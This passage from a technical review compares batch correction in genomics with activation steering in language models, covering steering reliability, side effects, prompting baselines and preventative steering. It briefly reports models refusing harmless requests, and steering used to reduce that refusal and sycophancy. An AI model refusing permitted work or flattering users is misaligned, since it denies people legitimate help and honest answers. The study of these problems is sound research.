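A small example shows why the direction matters. Suppose that T cells measure 0 and B cells 10 on one gene, and that the second batch reads 8 too high on that gene. Its T cells then measure 8, which is closer to the first batch's B cells than to its T cells, so the method wrongly pairs and merges the two types. If the batch had instead added 8 to a gene that measures the same in both types, the second batch's T cells would still have been closest to the first batch's T cells.

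The method also corrects cell types that occur in only one batch, using the offsets of the nearest pairs. This works only if the batch affected those cell types in the same way as the cells in the pairs.

Local offsets also make a method more able to fit noise. In Antonsson and Melsted's random-batch test, mutual-nearest-neighbour correction was one of the three worst performers. The other two were scVI, which uses a neural network, and LIGER, which breaks the data down into shared and batch-specific factors. All three often altered the data considerably.

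### Do the effects of two genes add up?

Geneticists also study interactions for their own sake. Activating two genes together may change a cell in a way that the effects of activating each alone don't predict. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested whether neural networks can predict the results of such combinations. They used data from an experiment in which researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line.

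Their additive baseline just adds the two separate effects:

expression with both = expression with gene 1 + expression with gene 2 − expression with neither

If another gene in the cell measures 10 normally, 12 when gene 1 is active and 13 when gene 2 is active, the additive baseline adds the two changes and predicts 15 when both are active. It uses no data on pairs. The seven deep-learning models in the comparison, five of them pretrained on large collections of cells, could also learn from 62 of the pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested the baseline and the deep-learning models on the other 62 pairs, using five random splits. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than the baseline.

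To find where adding the effects gives the wrong answer, they then compared the measured activity of 1,000 genes with the additive prediction for each of the 124 pairs. Of these 124,000 values, 5,035 (about 4%) deviated from the prediction by more than noise would explain, at a false discovery rate of 5%. The most common deviation was buffering, in which the joint effect is smaller than the sum, such as 13.5 instead of 15 in the example. Synergy, in which the joint effect exceeds the sum, made up only 0.6% of the values.

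None of the deep models predicted these interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. They mostly predicted buffering, rarely predicted synergy, and even more rarely predicted it correctly. They did poorly partly because their predictions varied too little. For most genes, three of the models predicted the same value regardless of which genes had been activated.

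The additive model therefore predicts most of the outcome, and flexible models trained on a few dozen pairs did not learn the exceptions. But the 4% figure does not estimate how often genes interact, because noise would have hidden smaller interactions. The test of pairs also used only one data set, from cancer cells.

Later work partly agrees. In tests on ten data sets, *Systema* found that simple averages predicted the effects of new perturbations about as well as established models. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks in which the pretrained models do better on some measures, and it considers the matter unsettled. Allowing for a little interaction can also help, as it did when Sun and colleagues adjusted the size of the shift for each cell type.

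### Steering that works backwards for some inputs

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages over many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs instead. They used the paired method of Panickssery and colleagues to compute an offset for each of 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's opinions and behaviour. They tested the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion parameters).

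For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour, at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the seven results and called its slope the question's steerability. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

Every set contained a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several sets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Some of the sets that responded weakly on average had two separate clusters of questions. The example with types A and B would produce this pattern, with the average lying between two groups that respond differently.

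Tan and colleagues identified part of the cause. They had randomised whether the target answer was labelled A or B, so the offset should not have favoured either letter. Yet in many datasets it worked much better when the target answer had a particular letter. That letter was B in a dataset on corrigibility and A in one on whether the model correctly identifies itself as a language model. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering usually worked better towards "Yes".

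This is an interaction between the behaviour and the answer format. Randomising the letters cancels each letter's own effect, but not differences in how well steering works with each letter. Adjusting the model's general preference for A or B wouldn't help either, because the bias is in how much steering moves that preference. Answer format explained a large share of the variation in some sets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

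Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Offsets computed without these instructions still worked reasonably well on the new prompts on average, but generally less well than on the original ones, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both versions of a prompt. This is a drawback for steering, because operators usually want behaviour that the model does not already show.

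Later results from Braun and colleagues agree with these findings. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that one reason may be that a fixed offset is too simple to approximate the change each input needs.

### Different needs or different responses?

A negative slope shows that the model's output moved the wrong way, but not where the interaction arose. The correct offset may differ between activations, as with types A and B. Or the same offset may be correct for every activation, and have been applied, but later layers respond to it differently from one input to another.

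Suppose that warm replies always measure 3 higher than their cold counterparts on some coordinate, so an offset of +3 is correct for every input at this layer. Suppose also that a later layer passes on only the amount by which the coordinate exceeds 5. An input that starts at 1 moves to 4, and nothing reaches the output. An input that starts at 4 moves to 7, and the output rises by 2. The offset therefore steers only the second input, even though the additive model holds exactly at the layer where it is applied.

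An operator can often tell these cases apart by computing a separate difference in means for each type of input. If the vectors differ, the interaction is already in the activations, and each type needs its own offset. If the vectors agree but steering affects the types differently, the cause lies in the later layers, and changing the strength or layer may work better than changing the direction. Tan and colleagues measured only the output, so their slopes could reflect either cause.

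Billa drew a similar distinction among individual failures, meaning prompts for which steering did not make the target word the most likely one. In the largest cluster (30–90% of failures, depending on the type of concept), the activations pointed away from the offset. In another 10–27%, the model was highly sensitive to small disturbances at that layer, and steering had almost no useful effect. Billa concludes that the model does not encode the concept for prompts in the largest cluster. But an activation may also point away from the offset because it starts far from the target and needs a larger push.

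*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more pessimistic account. It starts from the fact that a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions of different concepts must overlap. Each input has an ideal change, which leads from its current state to one that expresses the target concept fluently. A shared offset points partly along that change and partly sideways. The sideways part can help to bring out the target concept or suppress it, depending on which other concepts the input involves.

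Gao and colleagues argue that an operator can estimate the size of the sideways part but can't tell from difference vectors whether it will help, because different combinations of concepts can produce the same difference. Their experiments on 100 concepts are consistent with this. The argument covers only what one can learn from differences in activations, and running the steered model on similar inputs provides further evidence.

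### A task whose answer depends on a relation

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, found a clear interaction in the activations and traced how the model uses it. Their prompts state that an event is scheduled between, for example, January 13 and March 13, and continue, "This is the same time as between May 13 and". The right answer is July, because March is two months after January and July is two months after May. If the three given months are A, B and C, the gap is g = B − A and the answer is C + g, with January following December.

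They ran all 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations of months through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. When the three months were different, the model gave the right month 62% of the time, and the right month was among its three most likely words 85% of the time. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and broke it down into eight parts:

h(A, B, C) = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

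μ is the average activation over all the prompts. h_A is the average over prompts with the same first month, minus μ, and h_B and h_C are the same for the other two months. h_AB is the average over prompts with the same first and second months, minus μ, h_A and h_B. It contains the joint effect of the two months beyond their separate effects. The last part, h_ABC, is what remains after subtracting all the others, so the eight parts add up exactly to the activation. This decomposition extends the analysis of variance that genomics uses for groups and batches.

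A version with only two months and one coordinate shows how a joint part can hold all the information:

| | Second month January | Second month July |
|---|---|---|
| First month January | 4 | 0 |
| First month July | 0 | 4 |

The coordinate is 4 if the months match and 0 if they don't. Every row and every column averages 2, so neither month has an effect on its own, and their joint effect is +2 when they match and −2 when they don't. An operator must subtract 4 to make matching months look different and add 4 to make different months look the same, so the average of the two offsets is zero.

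In the real model, the joint part for the first two months, h_AB, is organised by the gap between them, so prompts about January to March and June to August have similar joint parts. The share of the variation that h_AB makes up peaks at layer 15. It falls around layers 17 and 18, while the three-way part, h_ABC, grows sharply and becomes organised by the answer.

Arora and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these parts. Subtracting h_AB from the last token's activation reduced accuracy most around layers 15–17, and subtracting h_ABC reduced it sharply after layer 17. They also removed everything except the average, μ, and one joint part. Keeping only μ and h_AB preserved accuracy until about layer 17, since later layers could still get the third month from its position in the prompt. Keeping only μ and h_ABC after that point gave higher accuracy than leaving the model intact.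 The separate effects of the months, which are all that an additive model contains, were not needed.

The three-way part also depends on h_AB. When Arora and colleagues removed h_AB at layer 15, the three-way part did not make its usual jump at layer 18. The model apparently works out the gap first and then combines it with the third month.

### Why the offset had to depend on the current gap

If the model uses the gap, changing it should change the answer. Arora and colleagues tried to move the answer by a chosen number of months, δ, using this rule:

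h′ = h + a·(m(g + δ) − m(g))

Here m(g) is the average activation over prompts with gap g. The term in brackets is an ordinary difference in means, but its value depends on the gap in the current prompt. To move the answer four months later when the gap is 2, the operator subtracts the average for gap 2 and adds the average for gap 6. When the gap is 5, it subtracts the average for gap 5 and adds the average for gap 9.

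With a coefficient of 1, offsets based on the gap became effective around layers 14 and 15. They weakened around layers 17 and 18, where offsets based on the answer became effective instead.

Arora and colleagues did not test a fixed offset, but one made by averaging these offsets over all twelve gaps would be exactly zero, because each m appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the twelve averages were arranged like the hours on a clock face of radius 1, moving three hours on from 12 o'clock would mean going right and down, by (1, −1). Moving three hours on from 6 o'clock would mean going left and up, by (−1, 1), so no single offset could move every hour three places forward.

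A fixed offset could still push all prompts towards one particular gap, for instance by adding the average for gap 6 minus the overall average. But it would leave the old gap's contribution in place, to compete with the new one.

The same experiment also shows that a shift can have little effect on later layers. The joint part for the first two months stays organised by the gap between them through all the later layers, but changing it beyond layer 18 has much less effect on the answer. The other two pairs of months also have joint parts neatly organised by the gaps between them, but removing those at any layer makes almost no difference to the answer.

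The pattern appeared in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. It held for weekdays, musical notes and, in the Llama models, hours of the day, as well as for months. The transition was more gradual in the Gemma models. Offsets that combined averages from prompts about hours with averages from prompts about months also steered the answers to the month prompts, so one set of offsets, indexed by the gap, can work for more than one subject.

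The task is still an extreme case, because the months form a cycle and so the required offsets cancel completely. The changes that make different texts warmer probably share a common component, which a fixed offset can supply. The full decomposition is also impractical for most behaviours. With twelve values per variable, adding a fourth variable would raise the number of prompts from 1,728 to 20,736.

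### What it takes to choose an offset for each input

An operator who can tell type A from type B can give each its own offset, +3 and −1, and correct both. But an input that gets the wrong offset ends 4 away from its target. If the operator misclassifies a fraction e of the inputs, the average squared error is 16e, compared with 3 for the fixed offset. Separate offsets are therefore better only if the operator classifies more than 81% of inputs correctly, and calling every input type A would already get 75% right.

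Separate offsets also have to be estimated from fewer examples each. Suppose that the difference measured in a single pair of examples has a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for each type of input, assuming that the operator always recognises the type:

| Pairs in the contrast set | Type A, fixed offset | Type A, own offset | Type B, fixed offset | Type B, own offset |
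|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

With 20 pairs, the fixed offset is better for both types, even though it is biased for both, but with 100 pairs, separate offsets are better. ComBat's approach to small batches suggests a compromise in which each type's offset is pulled towards the overall average, more strongly when the type has few examples.

Conditional steering needs the least information. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) defines it as adding the usual offset if the input meets some condition and adding nothing otherwise. In the example, adding +3 to type A alone would correct it fully and leave type B off by 1, which is much better than being off by 3. Singh and colleagues applied this kind of selective shift to toxic text. Conditional steering can't help if both types need substantial changes in different directions.

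Another option is to keep one direction and vary its strength. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied how strongly a weak word implies that a stronger one is false. For example, "some" strongly suggests "not all", but "warm" hardly suggests "not hot". Across 121 such pairs in four models, steering with one strength made the implied reading more common, but how much the models favoured it for each pair was no longer related to their original preferences (rank correlations between −0.02 and 0.05). Sorting the pairs into five grades, each with its own strength, raised the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.39.

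The experimenter supplied these grades, so the result does not show that a system could choose the strengths itself. Cho also shifted extracted representations and compared them with the representations of the two readings, without passing them back through the model. Adding the same vector to all the extracted representations preserves the differences between them, so the order was probably lost in the yes-or-no comparison, where a large enough shift puts nearly every item on the same side.

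### Offsets chosen by cluster

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the types from the data. It works on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each selected head, it sorts the positive examples into two to six clusters and the negative examples into the same number. It then matches each negative cluster with a positive one so that the resulting offsets point in directions as similar as possible. As the model runs, the method picks one of these offsets at each step.

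Wang and colleagues tried two ways of picking an offset for each input, neither of which directly checks which change the input needs. One uses the offset of the nearest cluster. The other, min-perp, uses the offset best aligned with the current activation, to disturb its meaning as little as possible.

The TruthfulQA score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model gained nothing by refusing to answer. Averaged over six models, min-perp improved the score by 34%, the nearest-cluster rule by 28%, and a single offset (the difference in means at the selected heads) by 16%. In Llama 2 7B, the single offset raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, while min-perp cut it to 15%.

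Much of the average gain comes from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from 0.28 to 0.57 with min-perp. Over the other five models, the average gain was 20% for min-perp and 6% for the single offset. The single offset was slightly better than min-perp on two of the six models. On two others, the best method was SEA, which applies the same matrix to every input and adds no offset. Varying the offset by input is therefore not the only way to improve on a single offset.

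In two further experiments, Wang and colleagues made the choice of offset more flexible, and scores fell. In the first, they dropped the matching and let each input combine any positive cluster with any negative one. This allows up to 36 offsets per head instead of 6, and it scored lower than the nearest-cluster rule on all six models. In the second, they also let the number of positive and negative clusters differ from head to head, and scores fell again on all six. This most flexible version did worse than the single offset on four models, tied on one and did better only on Llama 2.

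### Layers chosen by input

Gadgil and colleagues computed the offset in the usual way but varied the layer at which they added it. They used 13 of Tan and colleagues' question sets, with the same two models and the same measure, steerability. When they tried every layer on each question and kept the best one, average steerability was higher than with a single fixed layer, by 55% in Llama 2 and 86% in Qwen 1.5. The best layer was typically several layers away from the fixed one.

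Those gains require knowing the result in advance. To get a usable method, they trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from the text of the prompt, with 400 training questions per set. They also tested the predictor together with Learn to Steer, an existing method in which another network computes a new offset for each input:

| Offset | Layer | Steerability, Llama 2 | Steerability, Qwen 1.5 | Steered the right way, Llama 2 | Steered the right way, Qwen 1.5 |
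|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 1.26 | 1.49 | 75% | 83% |
| Fixed for each layer | Predicted | 1.50 | 1.68 | 85% | 85% |
| Predicted | Fixed | 2.10 | 1.89 | 90% | 88% |
| Predicted | Predicted | 2.36 | 2.07 | 92% | 92% |

With ordinary offsets, predicting the best layer for each input raised steerability by 19% in Llama 2 and 12% in Qwen 1.5. These gains were about a third and a seventh, respectively, of what always choosing the best layer would have given. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the predictor's moderate accuracy to limited training data. It may also be impossible to fully predict the best layer from the prompt, because which of the 32 or 40 layers works best for a particular question can depend on details that don't carry over to similar questions.

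Predicting the offset helped more than predicting the layer, but even with both, 8% of the questions still moved the wrong way. The gains varied more on longer answers. For truthfulness in Llama 2, predicting the layer raised the share of questions that ordinary offsets steered the right way only from 64% to 65%. For safety, it raised the share from 48%, no better than chance, to 56%.

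## What side effects have been measured in steered models?

An offset can change the target behaviour as intended and still change other behaviours. Under the additive model, if a feature such as length is part of many offsets, steering with any of them also changes length. For years, researchers checked for side effects with only a few tests, usually of fluency or general knowledge, so they could not tell how common side effects were.

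### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering towards one behaviour affects many others. They listed 67 possible assistant behaviours, such as empathy, humour, asking for clarification and making minimal changes to code. For each one, they computed a difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts, then added it to every token at a middle layer. They did this in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

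Some offsets did not reliably change the behaviour they targeted. Ong and colleagues stopped steering with those offsets but kept measuring those behaviours, since other offsets might still affect them. That left 52 usable offsets in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

The 96 test prompts covered six situations, including vague requests, coding problems and upset customers, to give different behaviours a chance to appear. For each offset, the researchers found the widest range of coefficients at which the text stayed coherent. They then generated four replies to each prompt at each of five evenly spaced coefficients in that range, about 128,000 replies per model in total. Another language model, the judge, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

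For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores for one behaviour against the coefficient. They averaged the slopes over all the prompts and multiplied by the width of the range:

side effect = average slope × width of the coefficient range

Suppose an operator steers towards empathy with coefficients of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average humour scores are 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. Humour rises by 0.2 points per unit of coefficient, and the coefficients span 4 units, so the side effect on humour is 0.8 points.

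Ong and colleagues then tested whether each average slope differed from zero by more than the variation between prompts would explain, correcting for the thousands of tests. The side effect was significant for 33% of the pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen. On average, steering towards one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, where an offset meant to make the model explain policies clearly also made it show more initiative.

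Steering with a random direction changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient. The typical significant side effect was about 30 times larger, so side effects don't seem to come from disturbing the activations in just any direction. However, the random-direction control covered only six measurements with one random seed.

The measurements were fairly repeatable. The effects ranked similarly when measured on separate halves of the prompts, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.86, and scores from a judge in another model family largely matched the main judge's. Agreement with human ratings was weaker. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two rankings met a preset standard of agreement for only four. The evidence that side effects are common is therefore stronger than the evidence about any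 particular pair of behaviours.

### One pattern behind many of the effects

In all three models, a single pattern, running from elaboration to terseness, explains about 64% of the variance in the table of effects. Offsets that increase initiative also tend to produce more examples and step-by-step teaching, and they make short, punchy answers rarer.

A feature shared by many offsets would produce a pattern like this. Suppose that the offset for behaviour i contains an amount e_i of the shared feature, and that each unit of the feature changes behaviour j by s_j. Then:

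effect of i on j = effect specific to the pair + e_i × s_j

If the initiative offset contains 2 units of elaboration and the empathy offset contains 1, the shared part of the effect is twice as large for the initiative offset as for the empathy offset on every behaviour. If the specific effects were all zero, every row of the table would be a multiple of every other row, and a single pattern would explain all the variance.

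The evidence fits this account well. How strongly an offset followed the pattern correlated at 0.93 or 0.94 with how much it changed the length of replies. The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues removed the usual relationship between length and score, which suggests that it does not arise simply because the judge gives higher scores to longer replies. The 67 behaviours move together under steering, but not merely because their definitions overlap. In unsteered replies, their scores vary mostly independently, and the strongest pattern among them explained only 9–10% of the variance.

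This confirms the prediction that shared features cause widespread side effects, but it doesn't show that elaboration is a nuisance. Someone who wants a model to show initiative probably expects somewhat longer replies. Recomputing the offsets from contrast sets balanced for length would show how much of the pattern is avoidable. Many side effects would probably remain even then, because about half of the significant ones kept most of their size when Ong and colleagues subtracted the pattern.

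### When two behaviours affect each other in opposite ways

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like these, depending on the model. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts into random halves, at least 95% of these pairs showed the same two signs in both halves.

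Cosine similarity, the usual measure for anticipating side effects, cannot predict opposite signs. It measures whether two offsets point in similar directions, and its value is the same for A with B as for B with A, so it must predict the same sign both ways. Across the three models, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit. The best of several refinements reached 23%, and which refinement was best depended on the model.

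It is tempting to conclude that the later layers must be turning the shift into something else. But opposite signs can arise without them. Suppose that activations have one coordinate for detail and one for caveats. Thorough replies contain more of both, so their offset is (1, 1). Replies that disclose uncertainty contain many more caveats but less detail, so their offset is (−1, 2). If a judge scores thoroughness by detail and disclosure by caveats, the effects are:

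| Offset | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness (1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Disclosure (−1, 2) | −1 | +2 |

Each offset increases its own target, but their side effects have opposite signs, even though the offsets have a positive cosine similarity of 0.32. The example includes no processing after the shift. The signs differ because each behaviour's offset contains everything that distinguishes its contrast set, while the behaviour's score depends on only some of those differences.

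The same thing could happen in a finished table of gene measurements. If an analyst added the average effect of one drug to every sample and then scored the samples with a signature for another drug, swapping the drugs could reverse the sign of the change in score. Opposite signs therefore rule out similarity as an explanation, but they do not show that steering differs from batch correction.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

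Ong and colleagues' forecasting method gives more direct evidence about the later layers. It uses between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered replies per model. For each reply, the researchers recorded the activations at the layer where they add offsets and at another layer four or five layers later. They then fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also fitted a linear probe r_j for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast for an offset v_i is:

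forecast effect of i on j = r_j · (W v_i)

W estimates how the layers in between change the offset, and the probe converts the result into a change in score. Swapping the two behaviours gives r_i · (W v_j), which can have the opposite sign.

To test the method, Ong and colleagues compared the forecast ranking of each offset's side effects with the measured one. They used only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes recognised reliably. The average rank correlations for offsets whose effects the method had not seen were:

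| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between offsets | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probes applied to the original offset | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probes applied after W (the forecast) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probes applied to the actual shift after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Including W raised the correlation by 0.06 to 0.10 over reading the offset directly, which suggests that the layers in between change how the offset affects other behaviours. But the gain is modest and W is linear, so the result does not show that these layers transform the offset in a complicated way. On all 67 behaviours the forecast's correlations were only 0.22 to 0.30, and in Gemma-3-12B reading the offset directly worked slightly better.

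The forecast can also predict whether steering will increase or decrease a behaviour. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right for 68% in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time. Cosine similarity was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the effects it ranked highest, so the differences are too small to establish that the forecast predicts direction better. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it covers more behaviours, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, while cosine similarity needs a working offset.

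An operator could use the forecast to choose what to test, but would still need to run the tests. The tenth of effects it predicted would be largest included only about a fifth of the actual largest tenth, although it got the direction of those right at least 90% of the time. A list of the behaviours that had changed most under other offsets was better at finding large effects, because some behaviours change under almost any offset. Which behaviour was affected explained, on its own, 34–49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while which behaviour was steered explained 5–15%.

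Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. Applying them to the actual shift after steering did little better than using W, so knowing exactly how the offset propagates through the model would not help much. When Ong and colleagues refitted the probes to the measured side effects of other offsets, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70, so the later activations contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract. Steering may push activations into regions that are rare in ordinary text, where those probes are less reliable.

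### What later layers do with a shift

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, asked whether a steered model computes with the altered activation or is merely pushed towards an answer. They trained a language model to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves.

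Researchers edited the model's activations at the token where it had written the state, leaving the written text unchanged. They added the difference between the average activations for the two values of the bit, restricted to 16 directions. In two versions of the task, the model then gave the next state that followed from the edited bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar edits in other directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not simply favoured one answer.

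This correction is close to ideal. The offset has its natural size and, as in the experiment with months, depends on the input's current state. Later layers use the result as they would an unedited state.

Common steering methods may work quite differently. Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made Qwen convert verbs from present to past tense, and another made Llama translate from English to Spanish. Each test prompt contained examples with shuffled answers, so it did not demonstrate the task properly, and the researchers also had a version with the correct answers.

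A steering vector as long as the difference between the correct and shuffled versions' activations had little effect, which suggests that steering does not work by recreating the correct version's activation. The vectors that worked were 77 times that length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Replacing the whole activation with the correct version's at the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at every remaining layer. This may be because later layers can still draw on the shuffled examples at earlier tokens.

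Shih and colleagues chose the two tasks because steering worked well on them, and a function vector is not an ordinary difference in means. Still, the results show how much steering can differ from batch correction, which never shifts data by more than the measured difference. A shift 77 times as large as the natural one probably affects more than the intended behaviour.

### Steering compared with prompting

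The side effects of steering matter less if the alternatives, such as asking for the behaviour in the prompt, are worse. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. Their benchmark, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly a reply expresses the target concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, such as changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics and social bias. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

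Most methods learned each of 500 concepts from 72 pairs of replies to the same instruction. In the main prompting method, another language model wrote a short instruction to include the concept. Yang and colleagues tried each adjustable method at a range of strengths. They expressed each of the eleven side effects as a fraction of its metric's range and averaged them, so 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

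On both models, every activation steering method that expressed the concept more clearly than prompting also had larger side effects on average. A-PSR, which learns a direction and varies its strength by token, raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the larger model, with an average side effect of 0.12. Methods that compute an offset without training, such as difference in means, generally offered a worse trade-off than methods that learn one.

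Weighting the side effects equally hardly affected this result. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven side effects, and in more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of side effect may therefore have reason to choose a different method.

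Yang and colleagues also tested whether steering learned from English examples works on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table compares plain difference in means with prompting. The scores are changes from the unsteered model in the same language, on scales from 0 to 2, with English before the slash and the average of the other languages after it. The overall score combines concept expression, relevance and fluency, and the last column gives the share of its improvement that remained in the other languages.

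| Model and method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46% |
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
| 9B, difference in means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 88% |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 95% |

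Difference in means did worse than prompting on every measure, even in English. In the other languages, the smaller model expressed the concept just as clearly but lost more than twice as much relevance and fluency as it did in English. An operator who checked only the target behaviour would have missed this interaction between the offset and the language.

As a control in the benchmark, Yang and colleagues also split the examples at random and used the difference between the two halves as the offset. On English prompts, this offset changed concept expression, relevance and fluency by less than 0.04 points each. The losses from difference in means therefore come from a difference between the two groups of examples, rather than from the procedure itself.

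In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé object to tests of this type because they reward a model for including a concept even where it doesn't belong, so some loss of relevance is part of the task. That doesn't explain the gap between the methods, though, since prompting was tested on the same task and lost much less relevance.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using a difference in means at layer 15. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for expressing personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting the same model, but only 51.4 for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that an offset can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot supply the facts a particular person would know.

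Side effects were large here too. Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models with prompting. These averages cover all trials, including some with coefficients as high as 20, and relevance approached zero at large coefficients. The comparison therefore overstates how much steering reduces relevance at a sensible strength.

### Side effects that summary scores miss

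A summary score can improve because steering suppressed unrelated outputs rather than the intended ones. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the aggregate scores did not show this. The paper suggests that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. If so, an offset that affects only its target in a pretrained model may also affect other behaviours after fine-tuning.

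Tests of general ability can similarly miss problems. When Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests, difference in means raised compliance with those requests by 8 to 32 percentage points, while scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, changed by between −7 and +1 points. But safety behaviour can shift even when general abilities stay about the same. Goyal and Daumé found this with ordinary steering, and *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for offsets added during training.

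### Adding the offset during training

Ordinary steering disturbs the model every time it runs. In 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme proposed preventative steering, which adds the offset only during fine-tuning. Their offsets are persona vectors, which are differences in means for character traits. To stop a model from learning a bad trait from its training data, they add the offset *for* that trait during training, then remove it afterwards.

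A one-number model shows why this could work. Suppose that the model starts with a trait at level 1 and the training data show it at level 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce 5. If an offset supplies 4 during training, the weights only need to produce 1, and the trait stays at 1 when the operator removes the offset. If the data show the trait at level 1, however, the weights have to cancel the offset:

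| | Data show level 5 | Data show level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No offset during training | 5 | 1 |
| Offset of 4 during training, then removed | 1 | −3 |

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training cut-off. This raised its accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93% but also made it more likely to invent things. They then compared adding an offset after training with adding one during training, each at the strength needed to bring hallucination back to its original level. Accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% when the offset was added after training, but was still 79% when it was added during training. MMLU scores dropped substantially in the first case and hardly changed in the second.

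They also trained the model on data that did not encourage bad traits. Preventative steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their original levels to about zero, in line with the right-hand column of the table. MMLU scores barely changed. This overcorrection was welcome, but it could be a problem for a trait a model should keep in moderation, such as caution.

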